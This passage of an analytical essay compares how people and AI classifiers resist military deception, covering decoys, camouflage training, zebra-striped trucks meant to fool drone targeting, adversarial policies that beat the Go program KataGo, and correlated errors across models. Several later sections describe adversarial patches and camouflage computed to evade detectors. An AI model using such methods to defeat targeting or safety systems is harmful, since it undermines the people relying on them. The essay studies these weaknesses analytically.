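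People who caught more false data did their main task more accurately, although they took longer on each problem. Those who raised more false alarms were less accurate at it. A warning is therefore worth giving if it makes people check the right things, but it can do harm if it just makes them more suspicious of everything.

When most reports are genuine, it is easy to underestimate how many of them a sceptic will reject. Suppose a headquarters receives 1,000 reports, of which the enemy planted 100. A sceptical analyst who rejects 70 percent of the planted reports and 20 percent of the genuine ones throws out 250 reports, of which 180 are genuine. The table compares this analyst with someone who believes everything and with someone who does only as well as the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's data.

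| | Believes everything | Sceptical analyst | Average judge of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted reports rejected (of 100) | 0 | 70 | 47 |
| Genuine reports rejected (of 900) | 0 | 180 | 351 |
| Planted share of the reports that remain | 10% | 4% | 9% |

The sceptical analyst makes the remaining reports more trustworthy by rejecting 70 planted ones, but also rejects 180 genuine ones. This suspicion prevents more damage than it causes if believing a planted report is more than about 2.6 times as damaging as losing a genuine one (180 ÷ 70). For the average judge of lies, the ratio would have to be about 7.5. If the enemy had planted only 10 of the 1,000 reports, the sceptical analyst would reject 7 planted and 198 genuine ones, or about 28 genuine reports for every planted one.

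An analyst who sets doubtful reports aside until a second source confirms them loses less information than one who throws them out. A classifier that abstains on doubtful cases makes the same trade-off. The proportion of false reports matters as much as the error rates, and the enemy chooses how many false reports to send, just as it chooses how many decoys to use.

### Intuition and written forecasts

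Intelligence analysts are much better at judging their own certainty than the experiments on lies might suggest. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit had written between 2005 and 2011, each with a numerical probability. In 94 percent of cases, the forecast was on the right side of 50 percent, meaning above it for events that happened and below it for events that did not. The spread of outcomes implies that always predicting the more common outcome would have been right only about 60 percent of the time.

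The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Their probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too close to 50 percent. The fault was worse on hard questions and on ones that mattered more to policy makers, which suggests professional caution. Mandel and Barnes corrected it with a formula that pushes each forecast f away from the middle:

$$t=\frac{f^{a}}{f^{a}+(1-f)^{a}}$$

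With *a* set at 2.2, a forecast of 75 percent becomes about 92 percent, and the average miss falls to 4 points. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same arithmetic as the temperature scaling Guo and colleagues used to reduce their networks' confidence, except that Mandel and Barnes had to increase their analysts' confidence. Mandel and Barnes chose *a* to fit the same forecasts they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

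They had to leave out some forecasts with vague wording or unclear outcomes, but the results remained good when they counted those as near-guesses. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2017) found that another 2,013 forecasts, which used words such as "likely", were also well calibrated but underconfident.

Security officials answering quickly do far worse. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partners. Participants estimated the chances that statements were true, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true 57 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, so they were more prone to believing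 false statements than to rejecting true ones. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

The two results are consistent if calibration depends on working conditions. The Canadian analysts wrote formal reports that they would have to answer for, while the officials answered 30 to 40 questions in a survey. A gunner or a drone operator under pressure is probably closer to the officials, and a strategic staff closer to the analysts. On familiar pictures, a classifier with a well-chosen T is likely to be better calibrated than the gunner. It is much less clear which would be better calibrated on a vehicle under a cover that neither has seen, because nobody seems to have compared their confidence on the same unfamiliar targets.

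Neither study of people shows how deception affects calibration. The Canadian forecasts concerned real countries, some of which no doubt had things to hide, but Mandel and Barnes didn't separate out the questions on which someone was trying to mislead the analysts.

### Stalin's suspicion

In 1941 Stalin doubted warnings of a German attack, though his mistake is usually described as a failure to doubt Hitler. The warnings came from Soviet agents, Churchill, and German deserters. Richard Sorge, a Soviet spy in Tokyo with access to the German embassy, sent several. In the week before the invasion, Stalin read a report from an informant inside the German air ministry that preparations were complete, and wrote an obscene note on it calling the man a "disinformer".

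Stalin had some reason to be suspicious of warnings that Germany would attack. Britain was losing the war and would have benefited greatly if Germany and the Soviet Union had started fighting. Some of the warnings named dates that passed without an attack, partly because Hitler postponed it. Germany was also planting false stories, some of which reached Moscow. In March 1941, the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, had forwarded accurate details of the German plan but judged that talk of war that spring probably came from British or even German intelligence.

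Stalin believed the Germans' explanation for their troops and treated the evidence against it as a provocation, meant to trick him into mobilising, which would give Germany a reason to attack. On the night before the invasion he allowed a warning to the frontier districts, but it included an order not to respond to provocations and reached many units late or not at all. The Soviet air force lost more than 1,000 aircraft on the first day, many of them on the ground.

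Stalin rejected mainly the true reports, much as the detectors in *SABRE* marked ordinary tissue as strange. If he had simply been too cautious, he would have rejected the German story as well. Telling him to be more suspicious would not have helped. This is one of the better cases for the "humans also err" argument, because the Germans exploited the ability that people supposedly add to a classifier, which is to ask who might be lying and why.

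### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre of a Soviet satellite system that watched for American missile launches. The system reported one launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as the highest possible. Petrov reported a false alarm to his superiors and waited. No missiles arrived. Investigators later concluded that the satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

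This was an ordinary error, not a deception, because no enemy had arranged the sunlight. It belongs here as the standard example of a person doubting a machine whose output showed no uncertainty. The satellite's software reported high confidence even though its designers had probably not prepared it for that combination of sun, cloud and viewing angle.

Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He expected an American first strike to involve a huge number of missiles, because five would do limited damage and invite retaliation. The system had been on duty for only about a year, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar showed nothing, though that was weak evidence because missiles would not have come over its horizon for several more minutes.

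Bayes' rule shows how much the first reason could matter. Suppose that, before counting the missiles, Petrov thought a real attack and a fault equally likely. If he also thought that 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, and that half of all faults would look like that, the odds would become 50 to 1 for a fault, or about a 2 percent chance of an attack. These numbers are invented, and Petrov recalled feeling that the chances were about even. If he did feel that way, he may have been weighing the consequences of being wrong as much as the evidence.

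An image classifier can't make this argument, because its input is a picture and its output is a label. It has no information about why anyone would launch five missiles, or about how recently engineers installed it. A designer could add a rule that treats small attacks as doubtful, and engineers later reduced this kind of error by checking the satellites against one in a different orbit. But a designer has to think of each rule in advance. Petrov applied general knowledge, acquired for other purposes, to a problem nobody had described to him. A large language model might do the same if someone gave it the whole situation and not just the picture. Asking one about five missiles would be a poor test, though, because Petrov's story is certainly in its training data.

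His reasoning could also have failed. If the United States had planned to begin with a few missiles aimed at Soviet leaders, the small number would have been a reason for alarm. An enemy who knows what an officer considers implausible can do it, as the Germans did when they attacked without the ultimatum Stalin expected.

One success can prove that a person is able to overrule a confident machine for good reasons, but it is very little evidence of how often people would, since even someone who is right only 5 percent of the time will sometimes succeed. We also know about Petrov because of how the night ended. He was one officer in a chain of command, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. Another officer on duty might have passed on the alarm.

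Another false alarm, in November 1979, adds some evidence. Data from an exercise appeared on American warning screens as a massive Soviet attack. Petrov's reasoning would have led the staff to believe the warning, because the attack looked exactly as a first strike should. Instead, they did the kind of cross-checking R. V. Jones recommended. They checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

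Yet even a long list of such cases could not show that officers are good at telling real attacks from false alarms, because there has never been a real attack. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have a perfect record so far. Measuring an officer's sensitivity would require exercises that mix realistic simulated attacks with realistic faults, without telling the officer which is which. The exercises would have to count both the simulated attacks dismissed and the false alarms caught.

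## Who learns faster to see through a new trick?

A trick does less harm if it works only once. To stop falling for a new decoy or paint scheme, an army has to notice it was fooled, work out what gives the trick away, pass that on to everyone who needs it, and cope when the enemy changes the trick. People tend to be better at noticing they were fooled and coping with changes, while software is much better at passing on what was learned.

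### Two years of bombs near Essen

In 1941 Germany built a dummy of the Krupp steelworks, its most famous arms factory, on open hills near Velbert, about ten kilometres from the real works in Essen. At night, its lights imitated a poorly blacked-out factory. By the usual account, it drew British bombs for about two years, until the British recognised it in 1943.

It is hard to say how many of those bombs the dummy attracted. In August 1941 a British civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, compared bomber crews' reports with photographs taken from their aircraft. Of the crews who reported attacking targets in the Ruhr, the industrial region around Essen, only about one in ten had come within five miles of their target. Many bombs would therefore have landed in the fields around Velbert even without the dummy. These errors also help explain why the crews were slow to learn, since a crew that doesn't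 know where its bombs fell can't find out that it bombed a dummy.

The dummy may have stopped being useful because of Oboe, a radio system, rather than because the British recognised it. Oboe told the leading aircraft where to drop their markers, and the crews behind them aimed at the markers rather than at whatever looked like a factory. The British used it to attack Essen on 5 March 1943 and did the first serious damage to the real works. Oboe was an independent channel of the kind R. V. Jones recommended, and it would have made the dummy useless even if nobody had recognised the dummy.

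Classifiers are worse than people at detecting their own mistakes. If software labels a decoy "tank", it learns to recognize the decoy only if somebody checks and corrects the label, then adds the picture to the training data. A gunner who hits a plywood tank may see the splinters and realize it was a decoy. But people often miss such clues too. The pilots who bombed tanker trucks in 1991 and reported them as Scud launchers had no reason to do anything differently the next night.

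### What photo interpreters looked for

Britain's wartime photo interpreters at Medmenham, west of London, had more time than the crews. They looked at pairs of overlapping photographs through a stereoscope, which shows depth, so a building painted on canvas looked flat. They also studied shadows and compared each photograph with older ones of the same place.

The older photographs were especially useful in Hamburg. In 1941 the Germans covered much of the Inner Alster, a lake in the city centre, with imitation streets and buildings, and built a false bridge farther out. Bomber crews using the lake as a landmark might have misjudged their position, but an interpreter comparing new photographs with last month's would have seen that the lake looked smaller.

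Once interpreters knew what to look for, they could also search pictures they had already examined. In November 1943 Constance Babington Smith, who led the section that studied aircraft, was told to look for a very small pilotless aircraft. She found one, a V-1 flying bomb, in photographs of Peenemünde taken months earlier. The V-1 was a hidden object rather than a decoy, but her discovery shows that a trained person may need only a short description, with no earlier picture for comparison. A classifier would have needed examples first, although it could then have searched the whole archive much faster.

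A sign that observers use to spot fakes can become a weakness if the enemy finds out about it. Before the second battle of El Alamein, in October 1942, the British set up dummy guns at Munassib, in the southern part of the front, and left them visibly inactive so that the Germans would realise they were fake. They then replaced the dummies with real guns. Observers who had recognised the dummies were more likely to be fooled by the swap than observers who had not.

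### Training people to break camouflage

Histories like these show that people can learn, but not how much practice they need. Experiments on camouflage provide better figures.

Chen and Hegdé (2012), in *Learning to Break Camouflage by Learning the Background*, trained volunteers on computer-made scenes, some of which contained a hidden object. They didn't tell the volunteers what the object was or show it separately, and gave feedback only after each answer. The volunteers improved greatly over several hundred trials, even when they never saw the same picture twice, because they had learned what the background normally looked like and could tell when something didn't belong. The training took an hour a day for two weeks, according to IFLScience's *Camouflage busting technique allows people instantly spot hidden targets*. A later experiment with a similar method, in *Satisfaction of Search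 Can Be Ameliorated by Perceptual Learning*, took about 43 blocks of trials over 11 days.

The six trained people tested in *Expert camouflage-breakers can accurately localize search targets* (Branch, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) could point to the hidden object, not just sense something odd about the picture. Their average d′ was 2.39 with unlimited time and 2.22 with only a twentieth of a second. When they clicked on the object's position, their average error was about 1.4 degrees in a scene 16 degrees wide. That would be too imprecise for aiming a weapon but good enough for pointing a better camera. Untrained people looking for objects that stood out plainly did about equally well.

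However, Branch and colleagues note that people who have learned the background through training also respond to pictures that contain no object but have the same overall statistics as pictures that do. An enemy who could reproduce those statistics might make trained observers report targets that were not there.

The best evidence on transfer comes from experiments with a control group. Neider, Ang and colleagues (2013), in *Training and Transfer of Training in Rapid Visual Search for Camouflaged Targets*, asked 48 students to find pictures of toys. For half of the students, the background consisted of repeated squares cut from the toy itself, which made it hard to see. The other half practised on plain grey. Everyone did 1,800 practice trials in five sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, and saw each picture for 150 milliseconds, too briefly to move their eyes around it. The researchers then tested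 both groups on camouflaged toys that neither had practised with:

| Practice | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged toys | 1.05 | 1.91 |
| Toys on plain grey | 1.27 | 1.62 |

For an observer with no bias toward answering "yes" or "no", the first group's gain is equivalent to going from about 70 to 83 percent correct, and the second group's from 74 to 79. Since the second group also improved, part of the first group's gain came from taking the test twice or from general practice at searching. The two groups ended up about equally cautious, so the first group had become better at seeing the toys, not just readier to say "yes".

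The group that practised on camouflage was about as accurate with the new toys as it had been in its last practice session. Neider and colleagues describe the same result in an earlier experiment by Boot, Neider and Kramer (2009), in which people could look around freely. Those researchers had suggested ignoring anything conspicuous, because the target was never conspicuous. People kept looking at conspicuous objects anyway, but they came to need fewer eye movements to reach the target and recognised it faster once they looked at it.

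This transfer is impressive but narrow. The new toys had new backgrounds, but the researchers had made those backgrounds in the same way as before, so people who had learned to deal with repeated squares could keep doing so. Neider, Sarno and colleagues (2021) found in *Training detection of camouflaged targets in natural scenes* that the background and the target both matter in outdoor scenes. After training on simulated airport baggage, people found unfamiliar kinds of target less often and needed more eye movements to find them, according to Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. Arthur Kramer, who worked on both the baggage and the camouflage experiments, recommended training people on a broad range of targets.

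Practice may also help drone operators who would otherwise stop searching after finding a dummy Kozerog launcher. Hegdé and Park (2019) report that camouflage training made people less likely to miss a second target after finding the first, and they describe the transfer to new scenes as strong but "narrow".

People seem to need almost as much practice as a machine when the skill is purely visual. Several hundred to 1,800 trials is not far below the thousands of images an engineer might use to retrain an existing classifier. People have a larger advantage when someone can tell them what to look for or when the trick is obvious.

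Obvious markings may not fool people for long. Troscianko, Lown and colleagues (2013), in *Defeating Crypsis*, had people hunt for hidden targets on a touch screen over many trials. According to Indiana Public Media, moths with high-contrast markings like zebra stripes were the hardest to find at first, but people learned to find them faster than moths that matched their background. The researchers suspected variety protects prey better than any one pattern, because a predator that has learned one pattern must start again with the next.

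### Zebra stripes on Russian trucks

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting pictures of Russian military trucks painted with black-and-white stripes. Ukraine was then stepping up attacks on supply routes far behind the front, partly with the Hornet, a US-made drone that uses AI to help find targets. One blogger said the paint was meant to confuse the Hornet's guidance, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), which reproduces a France 24 report.

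The style is called dazzle camouflage. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised it in 1917 to make it harder for submarine crews to judge a ship's course and speed. The stripes on the trucks are probably meant to fool classifiers instead. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) that a classifier learns the shapes, textures, markings and colours that its training pictures have in common. Russian trucks usually look much alike, so the classifier learns their normal paint too. Todd Humphreys, who studies navigation and AI at the University of Texas at Austin, says the stripes push the trucks out of distribution, meaning that they look different from the training pictures. The Marines who somersaulted past a robot exploited the same weakness.

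Humphreys expects each pattern to have a "brief shelf life". He says in Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that engineers would retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, the Russians would then change the paint, and the cycle would start again. The second pattern came quickly. Newdick (2026) reports in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that by 1 June, pictures showed both straight stripes and a leaf-like swirl. A spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said that Ukrainian developers were adapting too.

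Newdick doubts that the stripes will achieve much while people still make the critical decisions, because a person will notice a striped truck far more easily than an ordinary one. Brave1 says that a human authorises every strike. In July, Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reported that every drone in the war still needed at least one human operator.

But a person can see through the paint only if he sees the truck. An operator who supervises several Hornets and checks only what their software flags will never see a striped truck that the software misses. Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for this search phase, not the final attack. But if the operator watches the video himself, the stripes help him. So the operator's ability to see through the trick helps Ukraine only where people still do some of the searching.

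The stripes would also do little against a drone that relies on a thermal camera, since paint doesn't hide a hot engine. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, adds that much depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint reduces the heat they detect.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether the stripes work. One of the Russian bloggers who reported them thought they were unlikely to affect modern algorithms. The pictures are much weaker evidence than a measurement would be, because they show only that some Russian units considered the paint worth trying. Counting surviving trucks wouldn't show whether the stripes work unless the count compared striped and ordinary trucks on the same roads, because units might paint the trucks that face the most danger.

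### Racing the next coat of paint

The faster software is retrained, the fewer trucks a new paint pattern hides from it. Suppose Ukrainian drones fly over 100 trucks a day, and their software misses 90 percent of trucks in an unfamiliar pattern but only 10 percent after retraining. Operators watching the same video miss 30 percent, regardless of the pattern. If the Russians change the pattern every 30 days, the operators miss 900 trucks between changes. Software retrained after five days misses 5 × 90 + 25 × 10 = 700, and software retrained after ten days misses 1,100.

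With these invented numbers, software does better than people if retraining takes less than a quarter of the time between patterns:

$$\frac{\text{retraining time}}{\text{time between patterns}}<\frac{0.30-0.10}{0.90-0.10}=\frac14$$

That gives the engineers seven and a half days if the paint changes monthly, but less than four if it changes every 15 days. A side with slow engineers could therefore be better off with human searchers even if its software is much more accurate on familiar trucks.

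Engineers can shorten the delay by adding thousands of invented patterns to pictures of trucks and training the classifier to ignore the patterns, instead of waiting for photographs. Newdick notes that developers can train such systems quickly in simulation, but that it is unclear how hard it would be to overcome an endless supply of patterns. After Russia put car tyres on the wings of its bombers, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that programmers could work for a long time on one disguise and gain very little once the next arrived.

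Training for one pattern can also cause new mistakes. Since nothing else on the battlefield looks like a zebra-striped truck, engineers might train a system to treat stripes as a sign of a target. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, warns that a system trained too hard on a pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. The Russians could also paint stripes on wrecks to exploit what the system had learned, as the British did with their enemy at El Alamein. An operator could make the same mistake, but he would be more likely to question why a civilian vehicle had stripes.

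### Passing the lesson on

Once engineers have a fix that works, they can copy it to every drone that runs the same software. When a skill takes practice, though, each operator has to be trained in it. Training 1,000 operators for an hour a day over two weeks would take 14,000 hours of their time, and replacements would need the same training. Trained people are already scarce, and according to Meduza, drone units take many of them in armies that are also short of infantry.

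People also take what they know with them when they leave. During the Vietnam War, most American soldiers served for only a year. The American adviser John Paul Vann reportedly complained that the United States had one year's experience there ten times over, rather than ten years' experience. A trained classifier keeps its training when its engineers leave, but their successors may not know which pictures they used or why.

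Poor reporting slows learning for both operators and classifiers. If a drone crew destroys a dummy launcher and reports it as real, the next crew reads that the strike succeeded. The same report may also be used to label a training picture, which teaches the classifier that the dummy is a launcher. This error harms the classifier more than the crew, because people may hear rumours that contradict the official record, while the classifier has only the label.

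In practice, copying a fix takes longer than sending a file, because engineers have to adapt the software to many kinds of drone. A front-line drone may also have no connection to receive updates. People can share a lesson quickly when it fits into a sentence. "Some of their trucks have stripes now" can reach every operator by radio within minutes, and they can use it without practice. An ordinary classifier can't use the message until an engineer has turned it into training pictures.

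### A Go program that kept losing to the same idea

The clearest evidence on how machines cope with the next variant of a trick comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Go programs have been stronger than the best human players since about 2016.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo, a leading Go program that did not keep learning during the training. The attacker exploited KataGo's misjudgment of groups of stones arranged in a ring. It led KataGo to form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. The attacker won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It could still win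 when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, so the cause was not a lack of computing time.

Weak human players beat the attacking program because an ordinary club player can see the danger and the program plays badly in other respects. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from the program's games and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

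KataGo's developer then added ring positions to the training data. That is the same remedy as retraining a classifier on striped trucks, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports what happened next:

| KataGo version | Positions considered per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further training on attacks | 65,536 | 56% |

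The retraining did help, since the new attackers won less often than the original had. The researchers think the training made the attack harder and may have narrowed its range. But both attackers still used rings, with different shapes inside, and the second attacker's ring was larger and more oblong. According to the researchers, a human could easily play these positions correctly. They also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different network design, but freshly trained attackers beat both defences. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general point that a ring can be captured like any other group.

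The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because its attackers practised over a huge number of games on a copy that never changed. Nobody has been able to do that to a human player, and a person attacked this way might also have strange blind spots. In a real match, though, a person who lost to a ring would be suspicious of the next one, while a fixed program would lose the same game again. An enemy in war would rarely get millions of attempts against an unchanging copy unless he captured a drone and extracted its software. The tests are more than two years old, and newer versions of KataGo may do better.

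People do not always generalize from one deception to another either. The British were skilled at deception themselves, but this did not prepare them for Hitler's invasion hoax, which played on their fears. Go players have an advantage over military operators because they can see the whole board and the rules define exactly what a capture is.

### One example, or none

The strongest argument for human adaptability is that people can often handle something they have never seen. A drone operator who has never seen a zebra-striped truck still knows that paint doesn't change what a truck is. For most of the history of image classifiers, people were clearly better at this than the classifiers were.

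The gap between people and machines has since become much smaller, at least on ordinary pictures. The 2025 study that introduced the LAION-C test overlaid photographs with vertical lines, geometric shapes, stickers and other clutter that models were unlikely to have met in training. The best models matched or outperformed the best human observers. Lines and shapes laid over a photograph differ from stripes painted on a truck because they also cover the background. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a vivid pattern will defeat a strong modern model just by being unfamiliar.

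Models have also become much better at learning a rule from a few examples. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles published in 2025, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People who took the test solved about 60 percent on average. Leading models solved under 5 percent when the puzzles came out, more than half by the end of 2025, and about 85 percent in February 2026. The grids are clean and the examples illustrate the rule fairly, whereas a deceiver chooses examples that suggest the wrong rule. Even so, the scores are evidence that models as well as people can learn from so few examples.

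A vision-language model can also use the radio message. If an engineer adds "some trucks now have stripes" to its instructions, the model can apply that information without retraining. It can also describe an object as looking like a truck under strange paint, which a classifier with a fixed list of labels cannot do. One sentence could update every copy as fast as the network can carry it, combining the advantages of human operators and machine classifiers.

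The models in these tests were mostly large ones running in data centres. A cheap attack drone has to use a much smaller network that works without a connection and processes several frames a second, and this network may be far less adaptable than the best software available. A headquarters could have a large model re-examine the video afterwards and flag trucks that the drone missed. That would speed up noticing, the step at which classifiers are weakest, but it wouldn't help the drone that had already flown past.

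## Does the pattern of errors matter as much as their number?

If a disguise hides a truck from one drone, it may hide every truck that uses it from a thousand drones running the same software. Two forces can therefore have the same average error rate but miss very different numbers of targets on their worst days.

Suppose 1,000 observers each judge a vehicle, and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong. On average, 20 will be wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the number will usually be close to 20, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 4. If the observers are instead copies of one classifier and fail together, the average is still 20, but they are all wrong one time in 50 and all right the rest of the time, so the standard deviation is 140.

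This is correlated failure, in which many weapons or people fail at once because the same trick works on all of them. For cases between the two extremes, the formula is

$$\text{variance}=Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)r]$$

where N is the number of observers, p is each one's chance of error, and r is the correlation between any two observers' failures, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Independent observers would have a variance of Np(1−p), or 19.6 here. The part in brackets multiplies that by almost N times r, so even a weak correlation matters in a large force:

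| r | Chance that a second observer is wrong if the first is | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 4 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 44 |
| 0.3 | 31% | 77 |
| 1 | 100% | 140 |

Ten independent groups of 100, each with members that all succeed or fail together, would have an average r of 0.1. At least one group would fail about 18 percent of the time, but all ten would practically never fail at once.

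Correlated errors aren't always worse than independent ones. If every error kills one civilian, both forces kill 20 on average. An army that can absorb 20 mistakes in a battle may lose the war if it makes 1,000, so it should prefer independent errors. But if a single mistake would be a catastrophe, such as shooting down a nuclear-armed neighbour's aircraft, the identical classifiers are safer, because they err only one time in 50, while 1,000 independent observers almost always make at least one mistake.

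An enemy can remove that advantage. Suppose the classifier fails in one setting out of 50, such as when trucks have a particular paint. If nobody is trying to fool it, that setting comes up 2 percent of the time. An enemy who discovers this will use that paint on every truck, raising the expected number of errors from 20 to 1,000. If the observers all had different weak spots, no single paint would fool more than a few of them.

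### Do people fail independently?

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argued that people's mistakes are idiosyncratic. He wrote that thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake, whereas a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every weapon of its type.

He is probably right about thousands of identical mistakes, but people's errors are far from independent. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compared people and models on distorted pictures and found that one person's mistake predicted another person's response better than it predicted any model's. Soldiers have even more in common than volunteers in an experiment, because they learn from the same recognition guides and hear the same briefings. If a briefing wrongly says that the enemy has no dummy launchers in the area, every crew that heard it is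 more likely to mistake one for a real launcher.

Orders can also make people act on someone else's mistake. In 1991 two Marine brigades waited on ships in the Persian Gulf, apparently ready to land in Kuwait. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), the bluff convinced Saddam Hussein and tied up 80,000 to 100,000 Iraqi troops along the coast. Most of those troops may have had no opinion about where the attack would come. To misplace whole divisions, the Normandy deception likewise had to persuade only a few people.

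The Iraqi figure probably overstates the bluff's effect, since the Marines really could have landed and a prudent commander would have guarded the coast anyway. Still, an army's errors about where to deploy can be almost perfectly correlated, because one headquarters decides for every unit. When each crew decides for itself whether a vehicle is real, the correlation r is probably well above zero but well below one.

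### Does one trick work on different classifiers?

Copies of an ordinary classifier give the same answer to the same image file, but 1,000 drones don't capture the same image, because they fly at different heights, in different light and over different ground. The printed patches that RAND tested on a Jeep stopped working above about 100 feet, so they would have fooled only the lowest drones in a group flying at mixed heights. An r of 1 is therefore the worst case, even when every drone runs identical software. Using different sensors should lower r further, because paint that disrupts a camera image has little effect on radar.

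Using different versions of the software is less reliable protection. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes clothing patterns that look much like ordinary splinter camouflage but are computed to hide people from one version of the YOLO detector. The researchers tested the patterns on detectors from four generations of YOLO, scoring each detector's ability to find people from 0 to 1. Compared with random patterns in the same colours, the computed patterns lowered the score by 0.37 on average, and by 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the detector.

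This is a better test than many earlier ones because the random patterns rule out the possibility that any camouflage would have done as well. But the people in these tests were computer-generated. When the researchers computed patterns on real photographs and pasted them onto people in other real photographs, the score fell by only 0.02 to 0.06. Changing the clothing patterns to a different set of colours also removed most of their effect. Mud or faded dye might weaken them too.

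Some patterns also work on detectors with different designs. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports patches that transferred between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, an older design that finds objects in two stages. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), vehicle camouflage designed using two known detectors cut the precision of unfamiliar ones by at least 47.1 percent. That study's physical evidence is thin because the researchers projected the patterns onto model vehicles and photographed them with a smartphone.

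*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) found the opposite. Its patterns were meant to make a self-driving car's software misjudge another vehicle's position. A pattern computed for one detector generally failed on another, where the largest final shift was only 13 centimetres. This is probably because the detectors convert camera images into road positions in different ways. Shifting an object's apparent position by a chosen distance also takes more precision than hiding it, so using a variety of detectors may protect better against precise manipulation than against concealment.

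If an army buys ten classifiers, their errors may not be independent. If all ten were built from the same public detector, one deceptive pattern might defeat most of them.

### Asking several models

A headquarters could try to protect itself by asking several language models what a set of reports means and accepting the majority answer. That works well if the models' mistakes are independent. If fifteen such models were each right 75 percent of the time, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

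Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. On another set of questions with 349 models, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did accurate models from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain some of the agreement between accurate models, since both would be marked wrong for the same correct answer.

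More recent tests found the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote often selected a wrong one.

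*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) tested pairs of AI agents on the same missions. Two copies of one model both failed on 36.3 percent of missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6 percent. These figures imply that each copy failed on 36 to 40 percent of missions and that r was about 0.92, so a second copy was almost useless as a check on the first. In some tests one agent handed its work to the other and could have passed on a failure, but the effect also appeared when the agents worked separately. It was weaker, but still present, when the models came from different companies.

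People share mistakes on such tasks too. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of that experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. These programs also had substantial failures in common.

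Direct comparisons of people and models are harder to find. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If those values applied to the 1,000 observers, the standard deviation would be about 123 for models and 44 to 77 for people.

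There is good evidence that models share many errors, but not that they share three to five times as much as people do. The human range comes from other research, and the models were already old. Spiro also defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two forecasters answered "50 percent" to everything, their errors would therefore have a correlation of 1, even if neither knew anything about the questions.

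These tests give reason to doubt that a majority of models would catch a planted story, but they don't measure how often one would get through. None of them involved an enemy, and most used text rather than pictures.

### Practising before the attack

Shared weaknesses are most useful to an enemy who can find them in advance. With a copy of a classifier, he can try thousands of patterns in a workshop and keep the one that works. Failed attempts take little effort and don't warn the victim. He can also use the network's parameters to compute which changes to a pattern will disrupt its classifications most.

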